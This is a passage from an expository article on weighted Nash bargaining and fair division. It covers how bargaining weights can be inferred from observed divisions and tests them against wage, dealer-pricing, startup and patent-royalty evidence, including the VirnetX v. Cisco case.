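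*Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) proves that any concave function in place of the logarithm gives the same results for a somewhat wider class of values. One alternative counts k items as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and Montanari and colleagues show that it gives stronger guarantees against weighted envy. With this function, in the case of three heirs and three coins, each coin for the first heir adds at least 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27 to the weighted sum, while a coin for either of the others adds at most 0.1. The first heir therefore gets all three coins, which is closer to the exact share of 2.4 than the one coin the logarithm gives.

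That function is defined only for whole numbers of items. It fits seats or food parcels, but it would make no sense for a house and a painting, where the scale of each party's values is arbitrary. The logarithm still has an advantage for such estates, because rescaling a party's values does not change which bargain is selected.

#### Chores, and results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends the guarantees to estates that include chores, such as a debt or a building that needs repairs. The log rule does not carry over directly, because a negative utility has no logarithm. *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2025) proves that, for any positive entitlements, some division is efficient and satisfies an introspective variant of weighted envy-freeness up to one item. It proves the same for an extrospective variant. Efficient here means that no other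 division, even one that splits items, would make one party better off and none worse off.

Teh (2026), in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, settled the question for the strong guarantee by proving that a division that meets it always exists for goods and chores together, whatever the entitlements, and can be found in polynomial time. Teh also proves that there is no limit to the factor by which the guarantee can reduce total utility, even with two parties who have equal weights. A designer who insists on the strong guarantee for an estate with debts should therefore check how much total utility would be lost in that case.

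### Can a weight that measures power make a division fair?

Suppose Ruth gets 66.67 of 100 dollars because she discounts the future at 5 per cent and Omar at 10. Omar may be impatient because his rent is due. If Ruth instead gets 66.67 dollars because she paid two thirds of the cost of producing the 100 dollars, the weights and the division are the same, but only her contribution is offered as a reason why she *should* have more.

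Chen and Hooker's objection about unfair starting positions applies to the first case. They also criticise the axiom of scale invariance because it rules out comparing how well off people are, which they argue is necessary for judging fairness. One of their examples is a power cut after a disaster, where sending repair crews to the cities first reconnects the most households but can leave rural areas without power for a very long time.

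Researchers on entitlements have a good reply to part of this, because they don't derive the weights from bargaining. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues require the weights to be publicly known and accepted, and someone has to justify them beforehand from a will, a record of investments or a census. The guarantees also don't require comparing one person's gains with another's, because each heir compares the value of their own bundle with the value they place on the whole estate. This is enough when fairness means honouring claims. It doesn't help when fairness means meeting needs, as after the disaster, because the question there is how large one person's loss is relative to another's.

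The reply also applies only to the weights. If Ruth and Omar are each entitled to half of the 100 dollars, a fallback of 20 dollars for Ruth still leaves Omar with less than his entitlement. Work on fair division avoids this problem by setting every party's fallback to zero, but that choice is also a claim about what the parties are entitled to divide.

The plateau creates a further difficulty. Suppose heir A's entitlement to the estate rises from 0.65 to 0.85. The log rule gives A 90 and B 50 in both cases, so A may object that the larger entitlement brought no gain. The weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky rule that Dubra derived would follow the entitlements more closely, giving A about 96.6 and B about 17 at 0.85. A would get less than 7 units more than under the log rule, and B would get 33 less. The log rule is acceptable if an entitlement is a guaranteed minimum, since A gets 90 and the minimum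 is 85. Anyone who thinks the division above the minimum should also follow the entitlements has to accept the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and its much smaller total.

Payments raise the question of fairness again because they show how much users value capacity compared with money, and a poor user gives up more by paying 36 dollars than a rich one does. Kelly's model maximizes the link's total value in dollars, which is a sensible aim for companies that buy bandwidth but a doubtful one for households that need a connection to see a doctor. A designer who wants to keep the market but remove the influence of wealth can give users equal tokens instead of charging them money. With equal tokens, each heir to the estate gets 70.

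## Inferring weights from observed bargains

Suppose Ruth and Omar have divided 100 dollars, 60 to Ruth and 40 to Omar, and an outsider wants to work out their weights. If both value money linearly and neither would get anything without a deal, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. But equal weights give the same split if Ruth would get 20 dollars without a deal, because she then gets her 20 plus half of the other 80. Equal weights also give this split if neither would get anything without a deal and Ruth values money linearly but Omar values x dollars at x^(2/3).

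To predict the next bargain, the outsider needs to know which explanation is right. If Ruth got 60 dollars because of her fallback, she will get 50 when the fallback disappears, but if she got it because of her weight, she will still get 60.

### Fallbacks and risk aversion

When both parties value money linearly, each gets its fallback plus its weight's share of whatever is left. If they divide a sum K and have fallbacks of d1 and d2 dollars, party 1 therefore gets

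x = d1 + w(K − d1 − d2).

Rearranging the formula gives the weight:

w = (x − d1)/(K − d1 − d2).

An outsider who knows only that Ruth gets x = 60 of the K = 100 dollars she divides with Omar can't calculate her weight, because it also depends on their fallbacks, the amounts each would get without a deal. Her weight is 0.6 if neither has a fallback. If only Ruth has one, her weight is 0.5 when it is 20 dollars and 1/3 when it is 40. If only Omar has one, of 20 dollars, her weight is 0.75.

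Now suppose that there are no fallbacks, but that party 1 values x dollars at x^γ1 and party 2 values x dollars at x^γ2, with exponents between 0 and 1. The logarithm turns the exponents into multipliers, so the objective is wγ1 log x + (1 − w)γ2 log(K − x). Party 1's share of the money is therefore

wγ1/(wγ1 + (1 − w)γ2).

With equal weights, γ1 = 1 and γ2 = 2/3, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6.

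An exponent below 1 means that a person is risk-averse. With an exponent of 2/3, a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing is worth only about 35 dollars to Omar. Since the exponent multiplies the weight, risk aversion has the same effect on the division as a smaller weight. Omar with a weight of 0.5 and an exponent of 2/3 gets what he would get with linear utility and a weight of 0.4. If his exponent were 0.5, Ruth would get 60 dollars even with the smaller weight, 0.43.

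The three explanations lead to different divisions once the circumstances change. This table shows how many dollars Ruth would get:

| Change | Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Equal weights, Ruth's fallback is 20 | Equal weights, Omar's exponent is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The sum doubles to 200 | 120 | 110 | 120 |
| Ruth's fallback rises by 10 | 64 | 65 | 64 |
| Omar's fallback rises by 10 | 54 | 55 | 49.7 |

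Doubling the sum distinguishes the fallback of 20 from the other explanations, but it can't distinguish unequal weights from Omar's risk aversion. Raising Omar's fallback to $10 can. Ten dollars is a quarter of the $40 he was getting, but with an exponent of 2/3 it gives him 40 per cent of the utility. The new fallback therefore raises his share more if he is risk-averse than if the weights are unequal.

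Curved utility can no longer stand in for a weight when fallbacks vary. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and linear utility, the rule maximises Ruth's gain multiplied by (Omar's gain)^(2/3). If Omar gets z dollars and has no fallback, his factor is z^(2/3), the same as under equal weights with utility z^(2/3). If he has a fallback of d2 dollars, his factor is (z − d2)^(2/3), and no single utility function u makes this equal to u(z) − u(d2) for every d2.

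### What observed bargains can test

A single bargain can't test the weighted Nash rule, because almost any efficient division of a convex set fits some pair of weights. In *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011) ask whether many bargains can. They imagine an observer with ideal data, who sees the sum the parties divide, each party's circumstances and the division, but not the parties' utilities or their payoffs if they fail to agree.

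Their first result is that, without any restriction on the fallbacks, every rule that divides the whole sum is consistent with Nash bargaining. To prove this, they assign each party a fallback exactly as good as the share it received. For Ruth and Omar, these fallbacks are 60 and 40 dollars. No other division is then acceptable to both, so any theory in which nobody accepts less than their fallback predicts 60–40. The result holds even if the observer knows both utility functions.

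The theory becomes testable if the fallbacks do not depend on the sum and if, for each party, at least one variable affects only that party. In wage talks, for example, a worker's savings might affect only the worker, and the price of a firm's machines might affect only the firm.

The first consequence is that both parties must gain when the sum grows. The second is that when Ruth's fallback rises by a dollar, the growth in the sum needed to leave Omar's share unchanged depends only on Ruth's own share and circumstances. At the best division, one more dollar adds the same amount to the objective whichever party gets it, and the amount added through each party depends only on that party's share and circumstances. Since Omar's haven't changed, a dollar to him adds as much as before, so a dollar to Ruth must too. If the required growth differs between two bargains in which Ruth's share and circumstances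 are the same but Omar's fallback is different, the theory is wrong.

With linear utility, if Ruth's fallback rises by one dollar, the sum must grow by exactly one dollar for Omar to get the same amount, whatever the weights. For example, with weights of 0.6 for Ruth and 0.4 for Omar, a fallback of $1 for Ruth and a sum of $101 give her 1 + 0.6 × 100 = $61, and Omar still gets $40.

The test can't identify the weights, because any data that fit the weighted rule also fit the equal-weight rule with different utility functions. They would also fit a rule that maximises total utility or one that equalises gains. Chiappori and colleagues note that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule lies outside this family, so failing the test would be evidence against the whole family, but passing it wouldn't show which of its rules the parties used. Chambers and Echenique (2014) study the same three rules using data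 on money divisions and known fallbacks, without information about preferences.

An observer can recover the utility functions if some variable, such as the payment a party receives if talks fail, shifts each party's fallback without affecting how it values its share. The observer then learns each party's utility function up to its zero and unit, including how risk-averse the party is in its bargaining. The result also holds for unequal weights if they don't vary with these payments, as when raising Omar's fallback separated his weight from his exponent. An observer who already knows one party's utility function can also infer the other's. For example, if a firm cares only about expected profit, the observer can infer how risk-averse its workers are from its bargains with them.

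People also differ in ways the observer can't see. Chiappori and colleagues show that the utilities can still be recovered if these differences add a random amount to each party's gain that is unrelated to the variables shifting the fallbacks. That is a strong assumption for wage talks, since workers with good fallbacks often have other advantages.

Their analysis also rules out the convenient assumption that each party's percentage of the sum depends on both fallbacks but not on the size of the sum. Nash bargaining can't produce such percentages if the fallbacks matter only because they change what happens when talks fail. For example, if the weights are equal, Ruth's fallback is 20 dollars and the other party's is zero, Ruth gets 60 per cent of 100 dollars but 55 per cent of 200.

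An observer can learn from failed talks even without seeing how anyone divides the money. Under the same two restrictions, the smallest sum on which the parties agree must equal an amount that depends only on party 1's circumstances plus an amount that depends only on party 2's. If Ruth and Omar have fallbacks of 20 and 30 dollars, they need more than 50 dollars to make a deal. Raising Ruth's fallback by 5 dollars must raise that threshold by the same amount whatever Omar's fallback is.

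In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the sum and both fallbacks, and can also rule out risk aversion by having participants divide 100 lottery tickets for a fixed prize instead of 100 dollars. Each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, so utility is proportional to the number of tickets for anyone who values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. The experimenter learns little from an equal division, because people may simply like equal splits, so the useful rounds are those in which the fallbacks differ.

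### Workers' weights in wage models

Wage models show how much an estimate can depend on what the researcher assumes about fallbacks. In the standard model, a worker and a firm bargain over the worker's output. The worker's fallback is unemployment, and the firm's is an empty position worth nothing. The formula for linear utility then says that

wage = fallback + weight × (productivity − fallback).

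The wage rises by the worker's weight for each extra dollar of productivity, and by one minus that weight for each extra dollar of the worker's fallback. Researchers can estimate the weight from either response.

*Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2019) collects studies of how wages respond when a particular firm becomes more productive. These studies give workers an average weight of about 0.10, with an upper end of about 0.2. The paper's own estimate, from Austrian firms between 2004 and 2016, is 0.046. Macroeconomists use much higher values, with 0.5 near the middle of the range, and often choose the weight to make their models fit or to make hiring efficient.

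To measure how wages respond to a worker's fallback, Jäger and colleagues studied four reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Benefits depend on previous pay, and each reform raised them only for people in certain pay ranges, by as much as 28 per cent in 1985. The researchers compared the wage growth of employed workers in the affected ranges with that of other workers. Austria suits this comparison because people who quit can also claim benefits, after 28 days, so benefits are part of the fallback for a worker whose wage talks fail.

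The model predicts a large response. Someone who leaves a job spends about 10.4 per cent of the following years on benefits, and the standard version of the model assumes that they spend the rest in new jobs. The wages in those jobs should rise with benefits too. If wages rise by s dollars for each extra dollar of benefits, the fallback rises by 0.104 + 0.896s. With a worker's weight of 0.1, the wage rises by nine tenths of that:

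s = 0.9 × (0.104 + 0.896s),

which gives s = 0.48. Allowing for the 21 per cent of the time that people spend neither working nor on benefits lowers the prediction to 0.24.

The actual response was less than 0.01, and the estimates rule out anything above 0.03. In the model, a response of 0.01 requires a worker's weight of about 0.91, and even a response of 0.03 would require about 0.77. So the same model implies that workers get about 10 cents of each dollar of surplus when the weight is inferred from productivity, and at least 77 cents when it is inferred from benefits.

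The wage evidence fails the test described above. If a worker's productivity and fallback both rise by a dollar, the surplus stays the same and the wage should rise by a dollar, whatever the weight. The productivity studies suggest that the wage rises by about 10 cents when productivity rises by a dollar, and the Austrian reforms suggest that it rises by at most 23 cents when the fallback does. These add up to at most about 33 cents, so no single weight fits both estimates.

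Several other explanations for why wages didn't respond to unemployment benefits don't fit the evidence. Wages might be slow to adjust, but Jäger and colleagues found no response after two years, among new hires or in firms with flexible pay. Workers might not know what benefits they would get, but surveys suggest that they do. Collective agreements cover about 95 per cent of Austrian workers, which might leave little to bargain over, but average pay was already 34 per cent above the agreed minimums in the early 1980s. The predicted response is larger for workers likely to spend longer on benefits, ranging from 0.15 to more than 0.60 across groups, yet wages didn't respond in either the lowest group or the highest.

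The most likely mistake is in the choice of fallback. By the outside option principle, a worker who would rather keep the job than live on benefits doesn't get a higher wage when benefits rise. Jäger and colleagues also consider models in which the fallback is a rival employer's offer instead of unemployment. That would explain why most workers' wages didn't respond to the reforms. But recently unemployed workers seldom have such offers, so their wages should still have responded, and they didn't. If unemployment isn't the right fallback, we can't infer the weight from the reforms, and the estimate of 0.1 needs checking too, because it depends on how the fallback changes when a firm becomes more productive.

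### Prices between sellers and buyers

When a seller whose cost is c sells to a buyer who values the item at v, the same formula gives a price of c + w(v − c), where w is the seller's weight. Researchers usually see only the price. If the buyer's value is 100, a price of 60 fits a weight of 0.6 when the seller's cost is 0 and a weight of 0.5 when the cost is 20.

One approach is to estimate the weights, costs and values together. *Trading Graph Neural Network* (2025) does this for networks of dealers who buy assets from one another. In its model, the price in each trade is an average of the asset's values to the two dealers, weighted by their bargaining power. The asset's value to a dealer is the best price at which the dealer can sell it on, to another dealer or to a customer, minus the cost of holding it. Prices in later trades therefore help to reveal the values in earlier ones. But the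 model also assumes that the weights, holding costs and customer values depend in specified ways on the features of the assets and dealers. It relies partly on those assumptions to distinguish a strong buyer from a seller with low costs.

Sometimes the data leave out the negotiation. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) considers auctions in which the seller sets a secret minimum price, the reserve, and negotiates if the bidding doesn't reach it. If only one bidder values the item above the reserve, the seller gets its fallback plus a fraction λ of the difference between the reserve and the fallback. The best reserve depends on λ, and a seller with λ = 0 should set the reserve equal to its fallback. But the bid records don't include the negotiated outcomes, so λ can't be estimated from them. Wholesale used-car auctions do record the negotiations, and the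 paper cites work by the economist Bradley Larsen showing that sellers there get a substantial share of the gains, but not all.

The formula also assumes that each side knows how much the other stands to gain. In *Bargaining among partners*, Loertscher and Marx (2024) study bargains in which each party's valuation is private. Their weights multiply the parties' expected payoffs rather than their logarithms. A party with all the weight can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

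Suppose a seller who values an item at 20 dollars makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer. The seller knows only that the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A price of p earns p − 20 with probability (100 − p)/100, so the best price is 60. The buyer accepts with probability 0.4, although a deal could benefit both of them with probability 0.8. Buyers who accept value the item at 80 on average, so the average gain from a sale is 40 for the seller and 20 for the buyer. Someone who applied the formula to the completed sales would conclude that the seller's weight was 2/3, even though the seller had all the bargaining power, and would overlook the mutually beneficial sales that the price of 60 prevented.

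In this setting, power changes the size of the gains as well as their division. Loertscher and Marx prove that if the two parties' possible valuations overlap, the parties can make every worthwhile deal only if their weights are equal. Even equal weights aren't enough when one party owns the whole item at the start. If the buyer's valuation is always far above the seller's, these problems disappear. For example, if the buyer's valuation is between 200 and 300 dollars and the seller's is at most 100, a seller with all the power does best to charge 200, which the buyer always accepts.

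Loertscher and Marx suggest that hospitals and insurers may be in this second position, because a hospital's services may always be worth much more to an insurer than they cost to provide. A weight estimated from hospital prices could then describe how the two sides divide a fixed gain. They think a model with private information better suits some retail and media markets, where talks break down, as when a cable company and a broadcaster fail to agree and viewers lose a channel. In those markets, a weight estimated only from successful deals will be misleading.

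### Whether a weight carries over

A weight estimated from one set of bargains is useful if it correctly predicts another, even without an explanation of where the weight comes from. Similarly, an estimate of how buyers respond to prices is useful without a theory of taste. There is some reason to expect the weights to predict well, since they should stay the same as long as the parties' patience, proposal rights and size do.

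This defence requires the weight to stay the same when the fallbacks change. Chiappori and colleagues allow each party's weight to depend on that party's own circumstances, and under this assumption the weighted rule fits no more data than the equal-weight rule. A researcher who lets Ruth's weight rise whenever her fallback does can explain almost any response, and therefore can't predict which one will occur.

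The evidence on whether weights are stable is mixed. In the wage studies, the average weight changes little with how researchers measure productivity. It is 0.104 across all the productivity studies and 0.103 across those that looked at more lasting changes in productivity. But a weight of 0.1 predicts the effect of higher benefits very poorly.

*Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) provides a more direct test, by comparing bargains between an entrepreneur and one investor with bargains between an entrepreneur and two. It uses a standard model called Nash-in-Nash, in which each pair reaches a Nash bargain and takes the other pair's deal as given. These are the weights that fit the data best, with the model's mean squared error in each case:

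| Version of the model | Investor's weight, one investor | Error | Average investor's weight, two investors | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.055 | 0.500 | 0.102 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.355 | 0.040 | 1.000 | 0.066 |
| Revised model, best-fitting weights | 0.355 | 0.040 | 0.462 | 0.045 |

In the second row, an investor's weight nearly triples when another investor joins. Applying the 0.355 estimated from the simpler bargains would have given a badly wrong division. The revised model, which differs from the original only when there are two investors, fits the data better and brings the weights much closer together. Much of the apparent change in power therefore came from a poor description of the bargain. Even in the revised model, the weight changes from 0.355 to 0.462, which would shift more than 10 dollars of every 100 dollars of surplus.

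The results suggest that a researcher who finds a weight changing from one setting to another should first check the model's fallbacks, because an error in them will look like a change in power. For example, if Ruth gets 60 dollars of 100 and 110 of 200, her weight seems to fall from 0.6 to 0.55 when both fallbacks are set to zero. A constant weight of 0.5 and a fallback of 20 dollars for Ruth explain both divisions.

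### Weights in patent cases

Courts face the same problem when they decide what a company should pay for using someone else's patent. US law entitles the patent holder to at least a reasonable royalty, which courts usually estimate by asking what the two sides would have agreed to if they had negotiated just before the infringement began. Since that negotiation never happened, there is no division from which to infer the weights, and an expert using the formula has to get them from somewhere else.

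The leading case on this is *VirnetX, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (Prost, 2014), a US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decision in a dispute between Apple and VirnetX, which held patents on secure internet communication. VirnetX's damages expert, Roy Weinstein, estimated how much extra profit Apple had made from its video-calling feature, FaceTime. He started from an equal split, citing the Nash solution, then lowered VirnetX's share to 45 per cent because Apple had more bargaining power in 2009. Two versions of his calculation gave 588 million and 606 million dollars. In the first, each percentage point of VirnetX's weight added about 13 million dollars.

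The jury awarded 368 million dollars, and the court set the award aside, partly for other errors in how the jury and the expert had dealt with the value of the phones. Prost wrote that the Nash theorem gives an equal split only if certain premises hold, and that anyone who relies on it must show that they hold in the case at hand, which Weinstein hadn't done. His only reason for choosing 45 in particular was that Apple had additional power. The court was also concerned that starting from 50–50 would influence a jury even if the evidence supported a very different division.

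Before *VirnetX, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc.*, district courts had disagreed about whether to allow testimony based on the Nash solution. In a 2011 case between Oracle and Google, the judge excluded it, saying that it hid a 50 per cent assumption behind "an impenetrable façade of mathematics". Other judges allowed such testimony when the expert had tied the split to the companies' competitive position, or had used it only to check another method. In *VirnetX*, the Federal Circuit reasoned much as it had when it rejected a rule of thumb that gave the patent holder 25 per cent of the profits. It did consider the Nash approach better in one respect, because it divides only the extra profit from the patented technology instead of the whole profit on the product.

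The court's objection is sound, and it applies to any unsupported weight, not only 0.5. Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal weights, but it doesn't show that a particular patent holder and manufacturer are symmetric. Weinstein's adjustment also left unclear whether VirnetX's weak position meant a low weight or a poor fallback. If it meant a poor fallback, he should have estimated the fallback's value in dollars and left the weight unchanged.

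*Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* tries to answer these criticisms with a procedure for choosing the weight. Each side rates its own strength and the other's on a scale from 0 to 1. The patent holder's weight is the average of four numbers: the two ratings of its strength, and one minus each of the two ratings of the manufacturer's strength. The ratings can be based on the number of companies competing for the patent, the market share it would bring and the years left before it expires.

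Suppose one patent holder faces four possible licensees, which gives a rating of 0.75, and the patent would bring the manufacturer half of the extra market share it wants, which gives 0.5. The patent holder averages these and rates itself at 0.625. The manufacturer considers only the patent's life, a quarter of which has passed, and rates the patent holder at 0.75. The patent holder rates the manufacturer at 0.5, and the manufacturer rates itself at 0.667. Subtracting these last two ratings from 1 gives 0.5 and 0.333. The patent holder's weight is the average of 0.625, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.333, which is about 0.55. If neither side has a fallback and the profit is 20 per cent of revenue, the royalty is about 11 per cent of revenue.

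The procedure makes an expert's assumptions visible, so the other side can challenge them one by one. It doesn't show that the resulting number predicts what companies agree to. There is no evidence that bargainers average their opinions in this way, and the ratings can be, in the paper's own words, "somewhat arbitrary".

Deriving the weights from ratings can also count a party's fallback twice. The paper argues that a patent holder with several possible licensees is stronger because it can sell to someone else, but that option is a fallback, and the formula already includes fallbacks. In one of the paper's cases, the ratings are the fallbacks themselves. If the patent holder could earn 20 per cent of the total profit elsewhere and the manufacturer nothing, the patent holder's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Its share is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68 per cent. With equal weights, the fallback alone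 would have given it 60 per cent.

Past licences are a better source for the weight because they record what companies actually agreed to. In the same case, the Federal Circuit allowed Weinstein to base a different estimate on six earlier licences, although some of them covered other patents or dated from three years after the imagined negotiation. It held that the jury could consider these differences. An expert who knew the extra profit and both sides' fallbacks in such a licence could work out its weight with the formula above. If a manufacturer expected 40 dollars of extra profit per unit and paid a royalty of 12 dollars, and neither side had a fallback, the patent holder's weight was 0.3. Using that weight in a new case would assume that it carries over, which the expert could test by checking whether several comparable licences give similar weights.
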